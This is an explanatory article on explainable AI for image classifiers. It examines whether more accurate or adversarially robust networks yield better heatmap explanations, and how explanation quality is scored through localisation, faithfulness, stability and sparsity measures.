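# Do Better and More Robust Image Classifiers Give Better Explanations?

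## The three claims and what they are about

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn their internal weights, often millions of numbers, from labelled examples. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a particular photograph received a particular label. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which take a trained classifier and an image and return an account of what drove the prediction. The account is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by importance and shows the scores as colours over the picture.

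Networks that give the same correct label can have quite different heatmaps. Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, ran seven networks on a photograph containing Kahikatea, a conifer that grows only in New Zealand. All seven correctly flagged the tree. The heatmaps, which all came from one explanation method, marked different parts of the scene. Those for AlexNet, Inception-V3, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 lined up fairly well with the trees, and those for ResNet-50, DenseNet and SqueezeNet less so. Perhaps the last three networks relied on something other than the tree. Or perhaps they relied on the tree and the heatmaps are wrong, and the picture alone cannot settle which. (AlexNet, with the lowest accuracy of the seven on the Kahikatea test images, is in the better group and DenseNet, with the highest, is not, so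 one photograph is clearly not much to go on.)

Three claims about such explanations can be tested experimentally. The first is that explanations improve as the classifier becomes more accurate, the second is that they improve as it becomes more robust, and the third is that some explanation methods are more reliable than others regardless of the classifier.

### How the explanation methods work

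Most heatmap methods belong to one of three families, which differ in what they compute. Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the idea with a linear model. If the score for class $c$ were a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

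$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The heatmap shows the magnitude of $w$ at each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot, but this does not quite mean that the network needed that pixel. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object in *CRAFT* that the gradient describes the network only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the image, and that the gradients of large vision models are notoriously noisy.

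Activation-map methods start from a late layer of the network instead. A convolutional network applies many filters to the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers recording where in the picture it responded. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, gives each feature map $F_k$ a weight $a_k$ equal to the average derivative of the class score $s$ over the $Z$ positions $u$ of the grid, and then adds the weighted maps together to get the heatmap $H$:

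$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_k(u)}, \qquad H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k F_k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence for the class remains. The grid in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 is only 14 by 14, so stretching it over the whole photograph gives a blurry heatmap. Grad-CAM can therefore locate the cat but not its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM, which produced the Kahikatea heatmaps, multiplies the blurry heatmap by a fine-grained gradient image to recover detail.

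Perturbation-based methods ignore the inside of the network. They hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. In Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, the procedure is to draw a coarse random grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and darken the hidden parts. After $N$ such masks $M_i$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

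$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{p_1 M_1(\lambda) + p_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + p_N M_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar{m}},$$

where $p_i$ is the model's confidence, its probability for the class, on the image under mask $i$, $M_i(\lambda)$ runs from 0 (pixel hidden) to 1 (pixel fully visible), and $\bar{m}$ is the expected visibility of a pixel. In words, a pixel is important if confidence tends to be high whenever that pixel is visible. The masks are coarse for a reason, since switching single pixels on and off can swing the confidence on its own account. In one example a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE heatmap traced the "cow" to a black sheep. The price is time. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, used 8,000 masks per image and needed about 8.5 seconds for each heatmap, against 34 milliseconds for Grad-CAM and 26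 for the plain gradient.

Concept-based explanation tries to show what evidence a network used as well as where it is in the image. One such method, Fel and colleagues' CRAFT, factorises a network's activations on many image crops into a small set of recurring visual concepts. It then estimates how much each concept affects the output and draws a separate heatmap for each. When a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel", CRAFT traced the error to concepts resembling dirt and ski pants, both common in training photographs of people with shovels.

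### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average error on the training images small. A network that results from it, a standard model, can be very accurate and still fail on an adversarial example, an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person would not notice but the prediction changes. Adversarial training is the usual remedy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

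$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, $L$ is the loss (the measure of error), $\theta$ is the weights and $\delta$ is the alteration. The inner maximisation searches an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ for the alteration that raises the loss most. This set might contain, for instance, all alterations that change no pixel value by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

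Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates the solution with projected gradient descent. It alters each image in several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set. The program then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data, and repeats the process. The result is a robust model, and its adversarial accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after a worst-case alteration.

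### The claims as hypotheses

All three hypotheses share a dependent variable, a score for explanation quality. This is usually either a localisation score, which measures how well the heatmap matches an object that people have marked, or a faithfulness score, which measures how well the heatmap reflects what the model used.

The independent variable in the *accuracy hypothesis* is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Experimenters can vary it by comparing different networks or checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved partway through training. If the explanation method is held fixed, a zero or negative correlation between clean accuracy and the quality score would refute the hypothesis.

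In the robustness hypothesis, the independent variable is adversarial accuracy, which experimenters raise through adversarial training. The hypothesis fails if robust models score no better than standard models of the same architecture under the same explanation method.

In the *method hypothesis*, the independent variable is the explanation method, which experimenters vary while keeping the set of models fixed. The hypothesis would be false if the ranking of methods changed from one model to the next so that no method kept a lead.

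Any of the three claims could hold for one family of methods or one quality score and fail for another, so a test with a single heatmap method is weaker evidence than it may appear.

Jia and colleagues explain the intuition behind the accuracy hypothesis: a model tends to be accurate when it bases its decisions on reasonable evidence. An early experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues gives this some support. They showed 54 crowdworkers pairs of heatmaps, one from VGG-16 and one from the less accurate AlexNet, and asked which network seemed more reliable. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with a purely gradient-based method. So people could pick out the more accurate network without seeing it make a mistake. But the two networks also differ in architecture, and the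 workers judged how reliable a network seemed from its heatmaps, which a pleasing but unfaithful heatmap could also influence.

The argument for the robustness hypothesis starts from the fact that people ignore tiny changes to pixels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reasoned that a model that has learned to ignore them too will rely on features closer to the ones people use. Its explanations should then make more sense to a person. There is also a mathematical reason to expect cleaner gradients. To a first approximation, the worst alteration within a per-pixel budget $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Adversarial training therefore penalises that sum, which tends to push many entries towards zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained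 Neural Networks* (2026) uses such an implicit penalty to explain why gradient heatmaps are noisy for a standard ResNet-50 and sparse for adversarially trained ones.

A sparse heatmap is not necessarily faithful, though, and whether robustness leads to human-like features is disputed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that it does not necessarily do so, based on a study that generated test images from four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and evaluated 17 more.

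The method hypothesis needs the least argument. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while RISE measures the effect of blacking out large parts of the image, and there is no reason to expect two such different computations to explain a network's decision equally well. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several methods with the results of covering patches of the image one at a time, and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for the gradient-based alternative. The difference is in the expected direction, but both correlations are low, and the reference used for comparison was itself a perturbation-based explanation.

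### Three meanings of robustness

The word "robust" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature, because it applies to three different objects.

In the robustness hypothesis, "robust" describes the model's predictions. A prediction is robust if the label stays the same when someone alters the image within the budget, and adversarial accuracy measures how often this happens.

Robustness can also describe the explanation. Explanation stability is how little the heatmap changes when the image changes little. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) measures its opposite, sensitivity, as the average or largest change in the explanation under small, non-adversarial perturbations. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) recounts an earlier demonstration that an imperceptible change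 to an image can badly distort the heatmap without changing the prediction. Adversarial training seems to help only in part. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that it makes gradient heatmaps more stable under random noise, but still describes the results as "sharper but sometimes brittle". Stability alone does not make an explanation good, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable.

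Finally, a quality score can be more or less robust to changes in its own settings. Jia and colleagues counted a heatmap's pixels as marked if their values exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0, 29% of the marked pixels lay on the object, and they covered 48% of it. At a threshold of 0.1 on the same heatmap, 66% of the marked pixels lay on the object, but they covered only 11% of it. Scores that add pixels to an image and track the model's confidence have a similar weakness. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain background for a balloon, and that starting from a blurred copy of the photograph gives every method a higher score.

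### Where accuracy and robustness pull apart

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues used a toy problem to show that this loss can be unavoidable. Suppose one feature of the input matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to it. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an adversary can reduce its accuracy to below 1% by shifting each of them slightly so that the average indicates the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has adversarial accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ against this adversary. When $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% adversarial accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature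 has 95% accuracy with or without the adversary.

Results on real photographs are similar to those in this toy problem. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, range from 50% to 84% clean accuracy, compared with 93.58% for a reference model without adversarial training. However, some robust models match the reference on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, when the budget limits the overall size of the alteration. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce.

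Adversarial training puts the accuracy and robustness hypotheses in conflict. Nourelahi and colleagues report that, compared with standard training, it lowers a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.15% to 56.25% and raises its adversarial accuracy from 0.35% to 36.11%. The standard model should therefore have better explanations than the robust one under the accuracy hypothesis, but worse ones under the robustness hypothesis.

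Both hypotheses can still be true in a restricted form. Better accuracy might improve explanations among models trained the same way, while adversarial training might improve them enough to outweigh the 20-point loss in accuracy. Comparing one standard and one robust model cannot test this, because accuracy and robustness both change. AdvProp, a training procedure that mixes unaltered and adversarial images, provides a more useful case. The two AdvProp versions of ResNet-50 in the same study have clean accuracies of 77.01% and 77.31% and adversarial accuracies of 73.55% and 69.02%. Both measures are higher than for the standard or the robust model, so both hypotheses predict that the AdvProp models give better explanations than those two.

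## How the quality of an explanation is scored

Checking whether the AdvProp models give better explanations requires a numerical score for explanation quality. Researchers have proposed many such scores, which measure quite different things. Most of them can be calculated by hand for an invented image with four pixels. The image shows a car on a road, with pixels 1 and 3 belonging to the car, pixel 2 to the road and pixel 4 to the sky. A classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.9, and an explanation method gives pixels 1 to 4 importances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

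### Localisation

The coarsest localisation score is the pointing game. A heatmap is a hit if its most important pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the object. The score is the share of heatmaps that are hits, calculated for each object category and then averaged. The four-pixel heatmap is a hit because its most important pixel, pixel 1, belongs to the car. It would still be a hit if the other three importances took any other values smaller than pixel 1's.

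Box overlap uses more of the heatmap. A program draws a box around the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area where this box overlaps the human box by the total area the two boxes cover. Nourelahi and colleagues accept a heatmap as correct if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.5. The result can depend heavily on the threshold. In the example, which compares sets of pixels instead of boxes, a threshold of 0.2 keeps pixels 1 and 2. Only one of them is on the car, and the kept pixels and the car together cover three pixels, so the ratio is 1/3 and the heatmap fails. A threshold of 0.1 also keeps pixel 3, which raises the ratio to 2/3, and the heatmap passes.

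The area under the ROC curve needs no threshold. It suits cases where an expert has outlined the relevant region pixel by pixel. The program moves the threshold through all possible values, plots the share of object pixels kept against the share of background pixels kept, and takes the area under the resulting curve. This equals the probability that a random pixel $i$ inside the expert's mask $M$ has a higher importance $\phi_i$ than a random pixel $j$ outside it:

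$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,|M^c|}\sum_{i\in M}\sum_{j\notin M}\mathbf{1}[\phi_i>\phi_j],$$

with ties counted as one half. An uninformative heatmap scores about 0.5. In the example there are four pairs to compare. Pixel 1 outranks pixels 2 and 4, while pixel 3 outranks pixel 4 but not pixel 2, so the area is 3/4 = 0.75.

Every localisation score assumes that the evidence the network used lies on the object people marked. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may classify a car partly by the road beneath it, in which case a heatmap that correctly marks the road loses points. Objects in ImageNet photographs are also often so large that a plain Gaussian blob, used in place of a heatmap, reaches about 52% on box overlap. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore left out images whose box covers more than half of the picture.

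### Deletion and insertion

Faithfulness scores compare the heatmap with the model's behaviour and need no human annotation. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the most important downwards and records the class probability $p_k$ after each of $n$ steps. The score is the area under this curve,

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2},$$

and a low value is good, since it means that the probability collapsed early. Suppose that deleting the four pixels in the heatmap's order takes the probability through 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The area is then about 0.29. If deletion in the reverse order gives 0.9, 0.85, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.05, the area is about 0.64, so the heatmap's order is much better than its reverse. Real photographs have too many pixels for single steps. Nourelahi and colleagues removed 448 at a time, which makes 112 steps for an image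 of 224 by 224.

Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds pixels from the most important downwards, so a large area under the curve is good. It tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough on their own, whereas deletion tests whether the model fails without them. If the canvas is the same blank image that deletion ends with, the example needs no new measurements. Showing only pixel 1 is the same as having deleted pixels 4, 3 and 2, which left a probability of 0.5. The insertion curve is therefore 0.05, 0.5, 0.75, 0.85, 0.9, with an area of 0.64, which is also the deletion score of the reversed heatmap. Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant colour for deletion, so in their version these two scores need not match.

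Nourelahi and colleagues name two assumptions behind both scores. The first is that each pixel acts independently. Even the four-pixel example violates this slightly, because deleting pixel 2 lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.25 while pixel 1 is still visible, but by only 0.2 once pixel 1 is gone. The second is that an image with greyed-out pixels is still close to a real photograph. This seems more doubtful, because a classifier may never have been trained on photographs full of grey holes, and its confidence could fall because of the holes rather than the missing evidence. Both scores also depend on the replacement value and the model's initial confidence.

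### Retraining and filling in

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a remedy for the problem of the holes called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The procedure is as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every image in the data set by the heatmaps of one explanation method.
2. Remove a fixed fraction from the top of the ranking.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Repeat the training five times to average out chance.
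4. Do the same for larger fractions and for the other explanation methods.

The more accuracy falls after features are removed and the network is retrained, the better the explanation method. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) explains that, with retraining, a drop can no longer come from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed flat, as intended, until the procedure began to remove informative features, at 75% removal.

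ROAR takes a lot of computation, since every method and every fraction needs its own training runs. A more serious problem is that it doesn't test the network that someone wanted explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, and so mostly indicates whether the heatmaps find the key features of the data set. Suppose that pixel 3 of the car image is enough to recognise a car, but the original classifier ignored it. A network retrained without pixels 1 and 2 could learn to use pixel 3 and lose no accuracy, even if a heatmap that ranked pixels 1 and 2 highest was correct about the original classifier. The ROAR paper itself notes that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

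Another remedy is to keep the original network and fill in the removed pixels more carefully. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish several meanings of an "absent" feature. One can replace it with a fixed reference value, average over reference values drawn without regard to the remaining features, or average over the values it might have had given those features. The two averages agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) makes some use of this dependence with noisy linear imputation, which estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. The resulting score is called ROAD (remove and debias). With this imputation, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight explanation methods. The rank correlation between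 the results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* condenses a ROAD curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $f$ is the model's output. High values are good here. If the four-pixel probabilities came from such a curve, the heatmap would score 0.57 and its reverse 0.29.

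However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already found what looks like the same effect. Its method, InputIBA, did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth heatmaps, but smoothing the InputIBA heatmaps closed the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so a ROAR comparison between blurry activation maps and sharp gradient maps is hard to take at face value.

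### Scoring the numbers as well as the order

Deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD use only the ranking of the pixels. A heatmap with importances 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003 would get the same scores as the one in the example, although it gives a very different impression of how much the road matters.

Two other faithfulness scores take the sizes into account. Faithfulness correlation, which Göller and colleagues apply to Grad-CAM, draws many random sets of pixels of a fixed size and replaces each set with baseline values. It then takes the correlation between the resulting drop in the model's output and the summed importance of the pixels in the set. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), is stricter, because the importances have to predict the size of the drop itself. For random perturbations $I$ of the image $x$, and a model output $s$,

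$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

so a low value is good. Let every pixel in the example have brightness 1, and let removal set it to 0. Removing pixel 1 should then lower the probability by 0.5, and it does. Removing pixels 1 and 2 should lower it by 0.8 but actually lowers it by 0.7, a squared error of 0.01. The exaggerated heatmap predicts a drop of 0.97 for pixel 1 alone, and its squared error there is 0.22.

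Infidelity is based on the assumption that pixels' contributions add up. When the pixels in a four-pixel image interact, the heatmap's four numbers generally cannot match the drops in the classifier's output for all fifteen possible sets of removed pixels, so even the best heatmap will have some error.

### Stability

The simplest stability score is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the heatmaps for an image with and without added Gaussian noise, provided the noise does not change the prediction. SSIM is a standard measure of how alike two images look, and it equals 1 when they are identical. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* uses this score.

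Sensitivity measures the change directly. Max-sensitivity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity* introduced, is the largest change in the heatmap within a distance $r$ of the image:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|.$$

In practice, a program estimates the maximum sensitivity by sampling random neighbours $x'$ and keeping the largest change it finds, so it may miss the true worst case. Average sensitivity uses the mean change instead of the maximum.

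These scores assume that the explanation should stay the same when the image hardly changes, which is wrong if the model itself reacts strongly to the small change. A faithful explanation then has to change too, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity* warns that lowering its sensitivity could reduce its fidelity.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) responds by dividing the change in the explanation by a change elsewhere. The divisor is the change in the image for relative input stability, in the network's internal activations for relative representation stability, and in its output for relative output stability. The output version needs no access to the inside of the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* writes it as

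$$\text{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $z$ stands for the logits (the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities), $x'$ runs over nearby images with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value is bad: the heatmap changed a lot while the output hardly moved.

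The numerator is a percent change, so that methods can be compared even when their importances have very different ranges. But this also magnifies changes to importances that are close to zero. Suppose one noisy copy of the car image changes the heatmap to 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and another changes it to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1. Both are at a distance of 0.07 from the original, but the percent change is more than five times as large for the second copy, mainly because the importance of the sky doubled from 0.05 to 0.1. Sparse heatmaps have many values close to zero, so relative output stability may well penalise them for changes that nobody would notice.

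Stability also depends on the kind of perturbation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study of SHAP, an attribution method based on game theory, which found that shuffling feature values affected SHAP's stability more than other perturbations did, and that stability varied between data sets. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type and size of the noise.

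### Sparsity and dependence on learned weights

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how strongly a heatmap concentrates importance on a few pixels. With the $d$ absolute importances sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G = 1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}.$$

The Gini index is 0 when all pixels are equally important and approaches 1 when a single pixel in a large image has all the importance. The four-pixel heatmap has a Gini index of 0.375, and so does every rearrangement of its four numbers, including the reverse, because the index does not depend on where the important pixels are. Using it as a quality score assumes that an explanation is better when it concentrates importance on fewer pixels.

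Randomisation tests check whether the explanation depends on anything the network learned. Göller and colleagues use the Model Parameter Randomization Test, which replaces the learned weights with random ones, computes the explanation again and measures how similar it is to the original. Low similarity is good. (They judge the test unsuitable for Grad-CAM, for which the values were all zero or very small.) Another version scrambles the training labels and trains the network again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about cars, so a heatmap that barely changes after randomisation probably traces edges or other features of the photograph itself. Passing the test proves little, though, since a method that returned new random noise every time would also pass.

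### Faithful or only plausible

An explanation is plausible if it matches the evidence people expect, and faithful if it matches what the model used. The car example shows how the two can conflict. We know the classifier relies on the road because, with pixel 1 gone, deleting pixel 2 halves the remaining probability. The heatmap correctly ranks the road second, and its deletion score is good, but this ranking is the only reason its ROC area is 0.75 instead of 1.

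Suppose people had instead marked pixels 3 and 4 as the object, with the same classifier and heatmap. The model would then be relying mostly on background. The deletion score would still be 0.29, but the ROC area would fall to 0, the worst possible value. A heatmap that put all its importance on the marked pixels would have a perfect ROC area, but it would hide the model's reliance on the background, which is what someone checking the classifier would want to know.

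*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* requires a trustworthy heatmap to be sparse, stable and faithful. If "trustworthy" means that a person can rely on the heatmap as evidence of what the model used, these criteria are not equally relevant. Faithfulness scores are direct evidence of trustworthiness, subject to the assumptions about removal. Stability is weaker evidence, and relative output stability is somewhat more relevant than similarity under noise because it accounts for how much the model's output changed. A trustworthy heatmap must also, at a minimum, depend on the model's learned weights.

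Sparsity has little to do with how faithful a heatmap is to the model. A classifier that recognises a lawn by its texture may use the whole picture, in which case a faithful heatmap would be diffuse. A sparse heatmap is easier to read, which may make it more plausible to people. Localisation scores also measure only plausibility, unless the experimenter knows independently that the model used the marked region.

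### When faithfulness scores disagree

Even among faithfulness criteria, the choice of criterion can decide which explanation scores best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common ones: infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The last two use only the top-ranked features, in this case the top two. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only those features remain, and should be low, while comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed, and should be high. Both come from research on text, but sufficiency amounts to a single point on an insertion curve and comprehensiveness to a single point on a deletion curve.

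The proof is a small worked case. A model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations of this same output compete:

| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
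| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation comes first under each criterion. A has zero infidelity because it reproduces the four single-feature drops exactly. But its top two features, 1 and 2, give a score of only 1 on their own, whereas B's top two, features 2 and 3, give a score of 7. Removing C's top two, features 3 and 4, lowers the score most, because only features 1 and 2 remain. The rankings differ because the features interact. The model is otherwise ordinary, and adding a feature never lowers its score.

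The case proves that reversals can happen, but not that they are common among real heatmaps. There is some evidence that the problem also arises in practice. Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics to heatmap scores and found that the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues group eight criteria by what they test. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the importances predict changes in the output. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve test whether the output depends on the top-ranked features. Sufficiency and insertion belong to a group that tests whether the selected features are enough, or whether the remaining ones can change without affecting the output. ROAR is outside the scheme because it changes the model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single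 criterion is the correct measure, with the others as noisy approximations of it. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a heatmap can be read as several different claims, so an evaluator has to choose one before scoring it.

This seems right, but the criteria share common ground partly because the framework admits only those that judge an explanation by comparing the model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the network's internal computation would not accept that standard.

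They propose choosing the criterion according to what the explanation is for. Their own test case, the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, suggests that this settles only some choices. The purpose of a notice favours comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but it does not determine how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone, while two other factors independently add 3 and 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect equally assigns 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons omits both, even though correcting either one would help the applicant more than correcting either of the other two factors.

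For image classifiers, the same approach would use deletion to test whether a prediction depends on a watermark, and insertion to test whether the visible part of a half-hidden animal was enough for the label. If a study reports only that one model's explanations are "more faithful" than another's, readers can't tell which of these two properties it means.

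## The view that more accurate models give better explanations

The intuition that accurate models rely on reasonable evidence is appealing, but it takes several steps to get from there to a prediction about heatmaps. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

The first premise of this view is that more accurate classifiers rely more on the relevant evidence, such as the bird rather than the branch behind it.

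Premise 2: The explanation method reveals the evidence that the classifier relies on.

Conclusion: The more accurate a classifier is, the better its heatmaps are.

A test with a localisation score also needs the assumption that the network's evidence lies where people marked it. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) makes this assumption openly for brain lesions: the best explanation should highlight only the lesion's pixels, because those are the pixels relevant to the task. (Whether expert masks can measure a model at all is a separate problem.)

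### Accuracy that comes from the background

Background shortcuts are a counterexample to the premise that accurate models rely on the relevant evidence. If most photographs of boats show water, a classifier that uses both the boat and the water may well be more accurate than one that uses only the boat. But its heatmaps would score lower on localisation for marking the water, as the car heatmap did for marking the road.

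Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ran an experiment of this kind on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories with hand-drawn object outlines. They trained the network VGG-16 once on the original photographs and once on copies in which random pixels replaced the background. Their score is the share of the heatmap's total importance that lies on the object:

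$$\text{ObAlEx} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, b_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 for pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $b_{ij}$ is the pixel's importance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training on the original photographs gave higher accuracy, but training on the masked ones gave clearly better-aligned Grad-CAM heatmaps. The network was apparently using the background, and this made it more accurate and its heatmaps worse. One reservation is that the example heatmap for the second network comes from an image with a masked background. If the whole comparison worked that way, some of the improvement could simply reflect the lack of anything to find outside the object.

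Alignment can also change while accuracy stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues adapted a VGG-16 to 3,000 photographs of dogs and cats, then trained it for ten more epochs (passes through the training data), updating either only the final dense layers or the last two convolutional blocks. Accuracy did not change in either case, but updating only the dense layers produced heatmaps with a lower alignment score than updating the convolutional blocks did, for every explanation method they tried. However, the loss did fall when they updated the convolutional blocks. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore argue that accuracy is too coarse a measure, because it ignores how confident the network is in the correct label.

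Networks can also take shortcuts that don't involve the background. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images seem. These ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the images' technical quality, so a network could do fairly well by tracking quality alone, as VGG-19 seems to have done. Its predictions correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.56, against 0.50 for a network called EfficientNetB3. When the researchers controlled for the quality ratings, the correlations fell to 0.03 for VGG-19 and 0.20 for EfficientNetB3, so the network with better predictions had almost no information specific to authenticity.

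A shortcut only helps on test images that contain it, so high accuracy on photographs from many sources, with unrelated backgrounds, would be much better evidence that a network relies on the object. But the direct tests of the accuracy hypothesis described below all measure accuracy on images from the same collection as the training images, where shortcuts are likely to keep working.

### Whether heatmaps follow the prediction

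The argument also holds only if explanation methods reveal what the network used, at least as well for accurate networks as for inaccurate ones. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, found signs of the opposite. They used an existing collection of 30,000 small convolutional networks with different hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the activation function or the method of initialising the weights. For a given image, they measured how much changing a setting altered the prediction and how much it altered the heatmap. They tested four explanation methods: the plain gradient, two methods that average gradients over several versions of the image, and Grad-CAM.

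If heatmaps depend on predictions, a setting that strongly affects one should strongly affect the other. A setting could also affect the heatmap directly, not through the prediction. To separate these effects, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions, recomputed the heatmaps from them and compared the correlations before and after. The prediction had less influence on the heatmap in the best-performing networks than in weaker ones. For some methods, most of the setting's influence on the heatmap was direct.

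This counts against the accuracy hypothesis but does not refute it, because faithful heatmaps should differ when two networks give the same label for different reasons.

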